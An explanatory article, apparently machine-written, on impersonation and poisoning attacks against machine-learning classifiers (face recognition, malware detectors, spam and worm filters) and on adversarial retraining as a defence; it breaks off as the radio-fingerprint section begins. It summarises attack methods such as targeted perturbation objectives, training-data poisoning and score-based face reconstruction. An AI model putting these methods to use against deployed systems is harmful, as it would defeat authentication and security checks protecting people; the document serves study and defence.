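# Adversarial impersonation attacks on classifiers and retraining with adversarial samples as a defence

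## What an impersonation attack is and what retraining means

An impersonation attack on a classifier is an attempt to pass off a fake input as a chosen person, device, author or class. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames and wore them in front of face-recognition software. The technology site Motherboard reported that the software identified a white man on the team as the actress Milla Jovovich and a South Asian woman on the team as a Middle Eastern man. An algorithm had searched for colours that would make the software identify the wearer as the intended victim. Defenders often respond by making similar fakes and training the classifier on them, which is known as adversarial retraining.

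A photograph of Jovovich is a genuine sample of her class because it really shows her and no attacker has altered it. The photograph of the man in the printed glasses is a fake sample, made so that the classifier mistakes it for a genuine one.

### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. *A Genetic Attack Against Machine Learning Classifiers to Steal Biometric Actigraphy Profiles* (Garcia-Ceja, Morin and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a classifier that identifies people from their daily activity. Fifty-five people wore a motion-sensing watch for an average of 20 consecutive days. The researchers reduced each day to 24 numbers, the wearer's mean activity in each hour, and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers are the classifier's features, so each day is a point in a 24-dimensional feature space.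 The researchers used half of each person's days as training data for the classifier, a random forest that pools the votes of 500 decision trees. On the other half, the test data, which were not used in training, it identified the right wearer 63% of the time.

Security researchers extend the term "test data" to everything a classifier receives once it is in use, so a "test-time" attack is an attack on a trained classifier.

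For any day x and user t, the program returns a score f(x, t) between 0 and 1, its confidence that the day belongs to that user. The program's answer is the user with the highest score. A day on which two users tie for the highest score lies on the decision boundary between them, and even a small change that crosses this boundary changes the answer.

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues generated imitations without starting from any real day's data. They created random sets of 24 numbers, used the random forest classifier to score each set as the target user, and repeatedly kept and recombined the sets that scored best. The resulting imitations succeeded 94.5% of the time. This is a different measure from the 63% on genuine days, but the rate may be higher because the search pushes the target's score as high as possible, whereas people don't plan their days to raise that score.

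### Adversarial samples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial sample is any input that someone deliberately constructs to make a classifier err, and imitations are one kind. Many papers use a narrower definition that requires an original sample. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 E2025, describes adversarial examples as modified test samples that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction (NIST, 2025). Garcia-Ceja and colleagues gave their synthetic days a separate name, "impersonator examples", because an invented day has no original and so no true class.

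Where there is an original x, the attacker adds a change δ to it and submits x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest δ that the attacker is assumed able to make. Its size depends on how one measures distance, and three measures dominate:

- ℓ0 counts how many features changed at all.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

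A stated ε means little unless the reader knows which distance it refers to, as a made-up malware detector shows. The detector reads 100 features of a file, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results to a constant, and labels the file malicious if the total is above zero. One malicious file totals 0.4, and the attacker changes every feature by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the total. These small changes add up to a drop of 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which brings the total to −0.1, so the detector labels the file harmless. The change measures 100 in ℓ0, 0.5 in ℓ2 and only 0.05 in ℓ∞. Changing a single feature by 0.5 would give the same ℓ2 length but lower the total by only 0.05, and the detector would still catch the file.

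The eyeglasses fit none of the three neatly. Sharif and colleagues could recolour the frames as strongly as a printer allows but could not alter the rest of the face, so they were limited more in where they could make changes than in how large those changes could be.

### Three uses of the word "impersonation"

Researchers use "impersonation" in at least three ways, and the uses overlap enough to cause confusion.

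In biometrics, impersonation means passing as one chosen person. The older term was spoofing, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, used for any submission of a fake biometric trait to an authentication system. Work on face recognition then distinguished impersonation from dodging, in which the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised and can be mistaken for anyone else. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still defines both terms this way, and *Phantom* (2026) equates impersonation with targeted attacks and dodging with non-targeted ones.

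Impersonation is usually the harder of the two. If a system knows 1,000 people, a dodger has 999 wrong answers to aim for and an impersonator has one. For the 2016 eyeglasses, *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) gives success rates of up to 97% for dodging and 75% for impersonation. (Motherboard's figure was 90%, for fooling the Face++ software in particular.)

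The biometric sense has since spread beyond faces. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues cite an attack that rewrote one programmer's source code so that a classifier attributed it to another programmer, with an 81.3% success rate. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) copies the small hardware flaws by which a receiver recognises an individual radio transmitter. A newer attack on faces, *Ghost Attack* (2026), uses consumer electronics and a reflected image, a Victorian stage trick, to overlay the target's features on the attacker's in the space between face and camera.

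The second use is a category in surveys of machine-learning security, the "impersonate attack". It comes from *A survey on security threats and defensive techniques of machine learning* (2018), published in *IEEE Access* by Qiang Liu and colleagues, which divided threats into those during training and those afterwards. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020), drawing on that survey, splits spoofing of a trained model into evasion and impersonation. In evasion, the attacker alters samples so that a detector misses them. In impersonation, the attacker sends samples as though the victim had produced them, and so gains the same access as the victim. The term has kept its odd grammar in trade-press coverage such as Analytics India Magazine's *ML Models Are Prone To Security Threats. Here are Some Defensive Techniques*, and in a heading used by Garcia-Ceja and colleagues. The two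 categories are not sharply separated, since the 2020 survey lists malware detection among the targets of both.

Malware detection can involve both dodging and impersonation because of the third use, mimicry, in which malicious input imitates harmless input. For example, a spammer inserts words typical of ordinary mail, or a malware author pads a file with material from legitimate programs. The attacker imitates a whole class rather than an individual. With only two classes, dodging and impersonation are also the same, since a malicious file that avoids the label "malicious" is labelled "harmless".

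NIST has no separate class for impersonation. All three uses fall under evasion, which it counts as a violation of a system's integrity. It lists the eyeglasses among physically realizable attacks, as a way to evade detection or impersonate someone. NIST still makes the distinction that matters in biometrics by calling an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Its category of evasion also includes fraud that involves no optimisation. NIST gives the example of more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity-verification service ID.me in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

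Papers may therefore differ on whether "evasion" includes impersonation. NIST's definition is more useful for comparing attacks because it is based on when and how the attacker acts. Whether the attack is targeted can be stated separately.

### The targeted objective

An impersonator who starts from a real input x has to find a change that is both permitted and effective. In the notation of Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, with y_target for the label the attacker wants, the problem is to find

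min over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y_target)

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers set by training, and S is the set of permitted changes. Under a simple distance budget, S contains every δ whose length is at most ε. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the given label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score for that label. If the classifier gives the man in glasses a score of 0.02 for "Jovovich", the loss is 3.9, and a pattern that raises the score to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.1. Training also reduces a loss of this kind, but it does so by adjusting θ to fit correct labels, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the input to fit a deliberately wrong label.

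A dodger instead solves max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y_true), which drives the input away from its true class without targeting another class. Singh and colleagues give the general formula correctly, but their separate formula for impersonation uses the true label, evidently by mistake, since minimising that loss would only make the classifier more confident in the correct class.

Many face-recognition systems convert each photograph into a list of numbers and compare it with the list for an enrolled photograph, instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. An impersonator attacks such a system by reducing the distance between the two lists. This distance is the attacker's loss, ‖f(t) − f(s)‖, where f converts a photograph into its list, t is the target's photograph and s is the attacker's.

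For an impersonation to work, the system may first need to detect a face in the image. Singh and colleagues tested large eyeglass frames on a system that began with this check. For one of their five test subjects, a plain frame cut the estimated probability of a face from 0.83 to 0.54. They added a second term to the loss to reward a detectable face, and the optimised frame raised the probability to 0.87 while the impersonation still succeeded. Detection matters less to a dodger, who can hide their face entirely if the system raises no alarm when it finds none.

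### Attacks on the finished classifier and attacks on its training data

In all the attacks so far, the attacker changes only the inputs to an already trained classifier, which makes them evasion attacks in NIST's sense. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead inserts or alters samples in the training data so that the classifier learns something false. Biggio and colleagues call attacks that interfere with learning "causative" and those that only exploit a trained classifier "exploratory".

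The division between training-time and test-time attacks is older than the present interest in neural networks. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), Barreno and colleagues made it in 2006. NIST traces adversarial samples against spam filters back to 2004. The method of producing such samples changed in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each feature, to compute them directly.

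The two kinds of attack can overlap when a defender retrains. Biggio and colleagues count as training data anything collected during operation and used to retrain the classifier, so an imitation submitted to the classifier can end up in the next training set. If it has the wrong label there, the attack on the current classifier also becomes an attack on the retrained one.

### What the attacker knows

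NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit queries and see the answers. An attacker with knowledge between these extremes is gray-box. These definitions vary between sources. The 2020 survey counts an attacker who knows only part of the model as white-box, while NIST would call that attacker gray-box.

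Biggio and colleagues list what an attacker may know instead of using the labels. Their list covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives. Small differences in this knowledge can determine whether an attack succeeds. The synthetic activity profiles depended on the classifier's confidence scores, and when Garcia-Ceja and colleagues withheld those scores and revealed only the predicted user, the attack became much less effective.

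To judge a defence, one has to ask in addition what the attacker knows about the defence itself. There are three levels.

- **Unaware of the defence.** The attacker builds imitations against the classifier as it was before retraining. These are likely to resemble the samples the defender trained on, so this is the easiest attacker to stop.
- **Aware of its design.** The attacker knows that the defender retrained, and how the defender produced and labelled the added samples, but lacks the resulting parameters. Such an attacker can train a substitute in the same way, build imitations against that, and rely on the tendency of adversarial samples to transfer from one model to another.
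- **In possession of its parameters.** The attacker puts the retrained classifier's own θ into the targeted objective and optimises against it directly.

An attack at either of the last two levels is designed with knowledge of the defence and is called an adaptive attack. NIST asks for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly published defences that were tested on weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones. A success rate for a retrained classifier means very little unless it is reported with the attacker's level of knowledge.

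### Retraining

In adversarial retraining, the defender generates adversarial samples, or collects them from real attacks, adds them to the training data, and trains the classifier again on the enlarged set. If each added sample carries its correct label, the classifier learns to correctly identify the man wearing the printed glasses. In extra-class labelling, the added samples get a class of their own, and the classifier learns to flag such images as adversarial.

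## How imitations make genuine samples hard to classify

An impersonation attack can harm people unconnected to the attacker or the target. A mail filter that blocks spam written like ordinary mail will also block some ordinary mail. A classifier can misclassify genuine samples because imitations resemble them too closely, because attackers alter harmless inputs to look malicious, or because fakes enter the training data with the wrong labels. Retraining reduces some of these errors but can increase the others.

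### Overlapping scores

Suppose a detector gives every input a suspicion score and flags any input that scores above a threshold. Scores for genuine samples follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for imitations follow a curve of the same shape with an average of d, which shrinks as the imitations improve.

The defender wants to catch 95% of imitations. The threshold must be d − 1.645, because 95% of any bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its average. The false alarm rate is the share of the genuine curve above that threshold, which is Φ(1.645 − d). Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z.

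| Distance d | Threshold | False alarms at 95% detection | Lowest possible error with equal class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.355 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.355 | 9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.355 | 36% | 15.9% |
| 1 | −0.645 | 74% | 30.9% |
| 0 | −1.645 | 95% | 50% |

False alarms grow quickly as imitations improve. Between d = 4 and d = 3 they rise almost tenfold, although the detector still catches the same share of imitations. The defender can raise the threshold to flag fewer genuine samples, but then more imitations get through. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the two extremes of this trade-off. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, and one that flags nothing has 0% for both. Every useful setting lies on a curve between these points.

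The last column of the table gives the lowest overall error rate any classifier could achieve if imitations and genuine samples were equally common. The best threshold is then halfway between the two averages, at d/2, and the error rate is Φ(−d/2).

No training method can do better, because a classifier that sees only the score has to treat all inputs with the same score alike. When d = 2, the genuine curve is 2.7 times as high as the imitation curve at a score of 0.5, so about 73% of inputs with that score are genuine. The classifier's best choice is to accept them all and be wrong about the 27% that are imitations. The halfway threshold already makes the better choice at every score, so more training data or a larger model could not bring the error rate below Φ(−d/2).

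The limit applies to the information the classifier receives. If a score doesn't use all the information the features contain about the class, a better-trained classifier can increase d with the same features. Once a classifier uses all of that information, the defender needs new features to increase d further. The activity profiles described earlier reduced each day to 24 hourly averages, so no classifier could tell a real day from an invented one with the same 24 numbers. A minute-by-minute record might still separate them.

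Imitations can also get good scores without closely resembling genuine samples. For example, the search that produced the invented activity profiles used only a single classifier's scores as guidance. Such imitations may overlap with genuine samples only in that classifier's scores, and another classifier might separate the two using the same features.

Some attackers also can't remove every difference. Newsome, Karp and Song note in *Paragraph* that a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) has to contain whatever bytes exploit the target's vulnerability, however well its author disguises the rest.

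### When imitations are rare

In practice, imitations are usually much rarer than genuine samples. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an imitation, and a detector catches 95% of imitations and wrongly flags 1% of genuine samples, which is roughly the case of d = 4. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 imitations but also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine samples, so fewer than 9% of the inputs it flags are imitations.

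At d = 2, the same 95 true alerts would come with about 36,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.095%, which requires a d of about 4.75.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated it with a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 relates to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all of these and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He assumed these frequencies rather than measuring them, but the same reasoning applies to any rare attack.

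Because imitations are rare, overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a classifier. If 1 input in 1,000 is an imitation, a classifier that accepts every input as genuine is 99.9% accurate. At d = 2, the threshold that minimises total errors is about 4.45, and it catches fewer than 1% of imitations. A defender who wants to catch more has to tolerate more errors overall, nearly all of them on genuine samples.

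### Harmless files altered to look malicious

An attacker can also cause false alarms directly by altering a harmless input until the classifier labels it malicious. The altered input is no longer strictly a genuine sample, but it is still harmless, so blocking it is a mistake. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, tested how easily this works with Windows programs.

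Kozák and Jureček reversed seven existing tools that disguise malware. Such a tool normally alters a malicious file repeatedly until the detector classifies it as harmless. They changed the stopping rule so that the tool altered a harmless file until the detector classified it as malicious. Some of the tools insert material from harmless programs, and Kozák and Jureček made these insert material from malware instead. For the tools that follow the gradient of the detector's loss, they only had to reverse the gradient's sign.

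The harmless files came from a clean installation of Windows 10 and the malicious ones from VirusShare, a public malware collection. The researchers attacked two detectors: MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and a gradient-boosted decision tree model that reads features computed from the file. The tools left some files unchanged, most often because the detector had already misclassified them, and the researchers excluded these. That left 15,229 altered harmless files and 39,813 altered malicious ones.

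Three of the reversed tools were very effective. FullDOS made MalConv classify 97.6% of the harmless files it altered as malicious, and ExtendDOS reached 96.8%. MAB-Malware, which learns by trial and error which alterations work, reached 84.1% against the decision trees. When used for their original purpose, disguising malware, the three tools succeeded 56.0%, 43.5% and 74.8% of the time, respectively.

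The other five combinations of tool and detector succeeded more often at disguising malware than at making harmless files look malicious. GAMMA, for example, succeeded with 16.3% of harmless files and 36.3% of malicious ones. The results therefore show that some tools can cause false alarms very reliably, but not that false alarms are generally easier to cause than misses.

FullDOS and ExtendDOS exploit a weakness in what MalConv learned. Every Windows program begins with a header and a short program left over from MS-DOS, which Windows keeps only for compatibility. An attacker can rewrite most of this area without changing what the program does. According to earlier work by Demetrio and colleagues, cited by Kozák and Jureček, MalConv learned to base its decisions partly on this header. The altered harmless files therefore don't resemble malware in any way that matters, and a better detector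 could ignore the change.

An attacker who alters one copy of a program causes a false alarm on that copy, but the detector still accepts the original. The harm could be wider if altered files entered the training data. Kozák and Jureček tested this by adding their altered files to the training set of a new decision-tree detector. They measured how much malware it caught in a standard test set of 200,000 files at fixed false alarm rates.

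Poisoning with files from one tool at a time had little effect. The detector was trained on only 2,000 files and, before any poisoning, caught 62.4% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate. When altered files made up 10% of the training data, detection ranged from 59.6% to 63.7% for altered harmless files and from 59.8% to 63.8% for altered malware, so some poisoned detectors did slightly better than the clean one.

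The difference was clearer when the researchers combined files from all the tools in a training set of 30,000. At 10% contamination and a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught 83.9% of malware after training on altered harmless files and 86.1% after training on altered malware. The gap was about 1 to 2.2 percentage points at every false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The detector trained on altered harmless files would have to wrongly flag roughly 1.4% of genuine files to catch as much malware as the other detector caught at 1%.

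Kozák and Jureček conclude that altered harmless files are more effective for poisoning, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one type of detector, and most of the tools had optimised their files against MalConv, which works differently. The paper also does not state which labels the added files carried. If the labels were correct, the experiment was in effect adversarial retraining, and its results show a possible drawback of the defence as much as the power of an attack.

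### Wrong labels in the training data

Labels matter because training uses them to place the boundary. For example, suppose a detector scores every file from 0 to 10 and sets its boundary halfway between the average scores of the harmless and malicious files in its training data. If four harmless files score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four malicious files score 7, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are 2.5 and 8.5. The boundary is therefore at 5.5, and every file is on the correct side.

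Suppose an attacker gets four harmless decoys at position 1 into the training data, labelled "malicious". The average of the malicious class falls from 8.5 to 4.75, and the boundary moves from 5.5 to about 3.6. The harmless file at 4, which the attacker did not alter, is now on the malicious side.

A malicious file labelled "harmless" moves the boundary the other way. Suppose the attacker sends four malicious imitations at 5. The detector accepts them, and the defender adds them to the harmless training files. The boundary moves up to about 6.1, so the detector now accepts a malicious file at 6. It wrongly flags more genuine files only if the defender then lowers the threshold to catch such malicious files again.

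An attacker can gradually make genuine samples harder to classify if the defender retrains regularly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a "boiling frog" attack on a system that learned what normal network traffic looked like. The attacker added extra traffic during training and increased the amount each week. When the amount grew by 5% or 15% a week, the system missed many more attacks within a few weeks.

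Some early demonstrations that poisoning can cause false alarms involved systems that automatically wrote signatures, the byte patterns a network filter uses to recognise worms. One such system, Autograph, flagged computers that scanned the network as infected and derived blocking rules from the traffic they sent. Huang and colleagues recount that Chung and Mok attacked it by scanning the network to be flagged and then sending traffic that resembled legitimate requests, which Autograph learned to block.

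*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack on Polygraph, a more sophisticated system, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description. Each copy of the worm also sends a fake message that looks suspicious but contains no exploit. The system that collects training data labels both the worm and the fake message as worm traffic, so the fake enters the training set with the wrong label.

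Polygraph's statistical method gave each byte string a score, the logarithm of how much more common it was in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic. It blocked a message if the scores of its strings added up to more than a threshold. Perdisci and colleagues took a string from normal web requests, cut it into overlapping pieces of nine characters, and scattered the pieces through the fake messages. One such string was the browser name "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of normal requests.

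The browser name yields six pieces, and Polygraph scored each one separately. If a piece appears in half of the suspicious messages and 12.2% of normal ones, it adds ln(0.5/0.122), or about 1.4, to a message's score. A normal request with the whole name contains all six pieces, so its score rises by about 8.5. With enough pieces, ordinary requests from that browser score higher than the worm. The defender can then either block the 5% to 20% of normal traffic that contains the chosen string or raise the threshold and miss nearly every worm.

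Polygraph's designers reported that it could tolerate training data in which 80% of the supposed worm traffic was something else. Perdisci and colleagues defeated it at 50%, using one fake for each copy of the worm. The 80% figure was for accidental noise, which, unlike deliberate fakes, doesn't concentrate on the strings that would do the most damage.

Spam filters can be vulnerable even when every message is labelled correctly. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter, by sending spam full of words from ordinary mail. The recipient's organisation correctly marked these messages as spam and later retrained the filter on them, so the filter came to associate the ordinary words with spam.

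SpamBayes gives each word a score based on the share of spam messages and the share of genuine messages that contain it. In simplified form, the score is the spam share divided by the sum of the two shares. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 50 genuine messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, which marks it as a sign of genuine mail. After 101 attack messages containing "invoice" are added to the training data as spam, its score rises to 0.68, which marks it as a sign of spam. The score of a word that appears in most genuine messages would change much less.

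Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet postings. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine mail. Measured in words, the attack was much larger than 1%, because each message was so long. When attack messages made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

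A smaller, targeted version of the attack was meant to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the messages tested.

Newsome and colleagues found a similar attack on Polygraph that needed no wrong labels. The worm's author picks, say, ten strings that tend to occur together in 5% of normal traffic, and puts a random three of them in each copy of the worm. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of normal ones, so its presence in a message multiplies the suspicion score by six. This happens three times for a copy of the worm, but ten times for a normal message that contains all ten strings. The worm still scores higher only if the bytes it needs to work occur in fewer than about 1 in 280,000 normal messages.

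Adding mislabelled fakes to the training data makes this attack easier. But Newsome and colleagues found that even with perfect labels, collecting more worm samples would not improve the classifier, because each new sample repeats the same misleading pattern.

### How retraining changes the harm

Adversarial retraining is most promising when imitations and genuine samples overlap in the old classifier's scores but not in their features. Imitations that an attacker optimised against one classifier may have features quite different from those of genuine samples, and a classifier trained on them can learn to score the two differently. In the bell-curve example, this means increasing d.

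If the features of imitations and genuine samples overlap, retraining can only change which errors the classifier makes. Training on correctly labelled imitations then moves the boundary into the genuine class, which lowers clean accuracy. How far the boundary moves depends partly on the ratio of imitations to genuine samples in the training data. At d = 2, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each will put its threshold near 1. If 1 input in 1,000 is an imitation when the classifier is in use, it will raise about 15,900 false alerts per 100,000 inputs and catch 84 of the 100 imitations.

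Retraining's effect on how the classifier handles altered harmless files depends on which samples the defender adds. If these include harmless files with rewritten headers, labelled "harmless", the classifier can learn that the header is irrelevant. If the defender adds only disguised malware, the classifier may treat any rewritten header as a sign of malware, which would increase false alarms. Extra-class labelling carries a similar risk, because the classifier may learn to flag every altered file as adversarial.

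Wrong labels and misleading samples harm a classifier when it is retrained on them, so retraining more often on unchecked data gives the attacker more opportunities. Newsome and colleagues suggest using malicious samples that did not come from the attacker. A defender can do this by generating adversarial samples from files of known origin, provided the alterations don't change what the files really are.

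Data from real attacks need checking before they enter the training set. Nelson and colleagues proposed training small filters with and without each new message, and rejecting the message if it made the filter misclassify noticeably more mail. In a preliminary test, this method caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the messages in the targeted attack, because the mail they were meant to block had not yet arrived and the filters could not be tested on it.

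## Describing the attacker: goals, permitted changes and knowledge

A defender who plans to retrain on imitations has to know what kind of attacker would make them. Security researchers write this down as a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants and can do. For an impersonation attack, it should answer five questions:

- Whom or what does the attacker want to be taken for?
- What can the attacker change?
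- What still has to work after the change?
- What does the attacker know about the classifier?
- How many attempts can the attacker make?

The answers fill in the targeted objective from earlier, min over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y_target). The attacker's goal is y_target, and the set S contains only changes that the attacker can make and that leave the input working. An attacker who knows θ can calculate the loss L directly, and one who doesn't has to estimate it from the classifier's outputs or from a substitute model. The number of attempts allowed limits how many outputs the attacker can collect and how many imitations they can submit.

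### What goes wrong when an item is missing

In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) varied several of these items in attacks on VGG-Face, a neural network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. They assumed the attacker knew all the network's parameters and could alter every pixel of a photograph. They measured the alteration by σ, the square root of the average squared change in colour values, which run from 0 to 255. Noise became easy to see when σ was above 2.

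Success depended heavily on who impersonated whom. With σ limited to 2, a photograph of the actress Abbie Cornish could pass for 58% of the other celebrities, while one of the composer A. R. Rahman could pass for only 6.5%. With σ limited to 1.5, attacks between randomly chosen pairs succeeded 10.4% of the time, and attacks between young white men 25.65% of the time. If the threat model includes only the goal of impersonating someone, the defender may test random pairs and underestimate the risk, because an attacker may be able to choose a target, or an accomplice, for whom the attack is much easier.

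The attacker in this experiment edited a finished photograph. Someone standing in front of a camera can't do that, and a pattern on their face has to work from any angle the camera sees. Li and colleagues approximated this by looking for a single pattern that worked on several photographs of the same person. With σ limited to 2, the success rate was 39.9% for one photograph, 2.28% for two and 0.6% for three. A defender who doesn't specify what the attacker can change might therefore fill the training set with faint pixel noise that nobody could reproduce in front of a camera. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. They separate digital attacks from physical ones for this reason, and note that most research has concentrated on digital attacks.

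Limiting σ also means assuming that someone, such as a guard, would notice a conspicuous change. At an unattended door, the attacker can wear something conspicuous, such as the printed eyeglasses.

If the threat model doesn't specify what must still work after the attacker's changes, useless imitations count as successes. A forged radio message that the receiver can't decode gains the attacker nothing, even if the classifier attributes it to the imitated device. A defender who trains on such messages learns little about how the classifier would handle usable ones.

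To see how much the attacker's knowledge mattered, Li and colleagues tested 10,000 of their altered photographs on a second network, AlexNet, which they had adapted to the same set of faces. AlexNet misidentified most of them, but never as the intended target. This result probably understates how well imitations can transfer, because the algorithm stopped altering each photograph as soon as VGG-Face classified it as the target. Imitations that fooled the original network by a wider margin have transferred much better, as the face attacks below show. A defender who overestimates the attacker's knowledge may give up accuracy on unaltered inputs to stop an attack that nobody can carry out, while one who underestimates it will test the classifier against attacks that are too weak.

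The number of attempts matters even for an attacker with no skill. The false match rate of a face-recognition system is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Some papers use "false acceptance rate" for much the same thing. If the rate is p and an attacker tries n unrelated faces, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the tries are independent. When p is 0.1%, ten tries give a 1% chance of success and 1,000 tries give 63%. When p is one in a million, 1,000 tries give 0.1%.

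Researchers designed faces called "MasterFaces" to match many people at once, hoping they would succeed more often than the false match rate. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), follow-up studies found that they did no better than this rate on recent systems under realistic conditions.

A success rate also means little without the system's threshold. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a test of silicone masks custom-made for eight people on two commercial systems. The systems accepted the masks up to 28.2% of the time when the false acceptance rate was set to 0.1%, but rejected the masks when it was set to 0.01%. *Ghost Attack* used much looser settings of 1% and 5%, and photographed images on a laptop screen instead of live people, so its results may not carry over to a high-security system.

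### Faces

*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes an early physical attack using a web camera and an ordinary projector. The attacker had at least one photograph of the target, could project any pattern onto their own face, and knew roughly how the room was lit. They knew two open-source models, FaceNet and SphereFace, completely. They did not know the parameters of a commercial system, so they made the pattern using FaceNet and hoped it would also work on the commercial system.

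The attacker first had to calibrate the camera and projector. Matching points in their views showed where each part of the pattern would land, and projecting test colours onto a white background showed how the camera would record them. An algorithm then searched for a pattern that brought the model's list of numbers for the attacker's face closer to its list for the target's face.

The pattern also had to keep working when the attacker's head moved slightly. The usual method calculates a separate loss for every shifted, rotated or resized copy of the attacker's photograph. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the copies into one image and optimised the pattern for that image and the original together. This was less exact, but fast enough to use in real time.

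Twenty-five volunteers tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, with the threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. The attack succeeded for 23 of them on FaceNet, 21 on SphereFace and 15 on the commercial system. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the commercial system is wide, from about 41% to 77%.

The criterion for success was also quite lenient, because the camera recorded the volunteer for about 30 seconds and the attempt counted as a success if any one image passed the threshold. A system that locked after a few failed images might have stopped some of these attempts. The attack tended to fail when the room light was too strong, when the projector was out of focus, or when the pattern covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected a face.

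*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that succeeded at a much stricter setting and needed no photograph of the target. Kim and colleagues tested it on Amazon's Rekognition service, which compares two faces and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement. With 100 scored queries per target, the attack passed that threshold for 92.8% of targets in a standard set of photographs. An earlier attack, which Kim and colleagues rebuilt and ran with the same number of queries, passed it for 0.33%.

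The attack works because the attacker learns something about the enrolled face from each score. If x is the list of numbers for a submitted photograph and y is the list for the enrolled one, the similarity score is roughly the dot product x · y. Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the attacker submitted photographs with the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the scores were 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the attacker would know that y is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

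Real lists have more than 100 numbers, so 100 scores give only an estimate. The attacker calculates this estimate using their own open-source model, and a second network turns it into a picture of a face. The pictures didn't look much like the targets to a human, but some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the target.

The attack therefore relies on the attacker's model arranging faces much as the victim's does. Its success rate ranged from 32.63% to 89.27% against three open-source models, with the false match rate set to one in a million. The lowest rate was against the model that differed from the attacker's in architecture, training data and training loss. The rate fell to 0.13% against a model trained with a method that distorts this shared arrangement.

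The number of queries mattered most at high thresholds. At thresholds of 80 and 90, success approached 100% with 60 queries, while at 99 it stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply. The limit of 100 queries covers only comparisons with the enrolled face. The method also uses the service's scores for comparisons between the attacker's own photographs. A limit per enrolled person would not count these comparisons, and an attacker could collect the scores once and reuse them.

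Kim and colleagues submitted their pictures directly as files. An attacker at an airport gate would have to present the picture to a camera, which might have software that checks for masks and printouts. The two face studies describe quite different attackers, so a defender who trained only on projected-light samples would have no reason to expect protection from reconstructed faces. Hiding the scores would prevent most people from carrying out the reconstruction attack, but not an insider who can read the system's raw responses.

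### Radio fingerprints

A radio transmitter's fingerprint consists of small hardware flaws, such as a frequency that is slightly too high. In *Replicating the Signature*, published in July 2026, two researchers at Oregon State University forged the fingerprints of Bluetooth devices.

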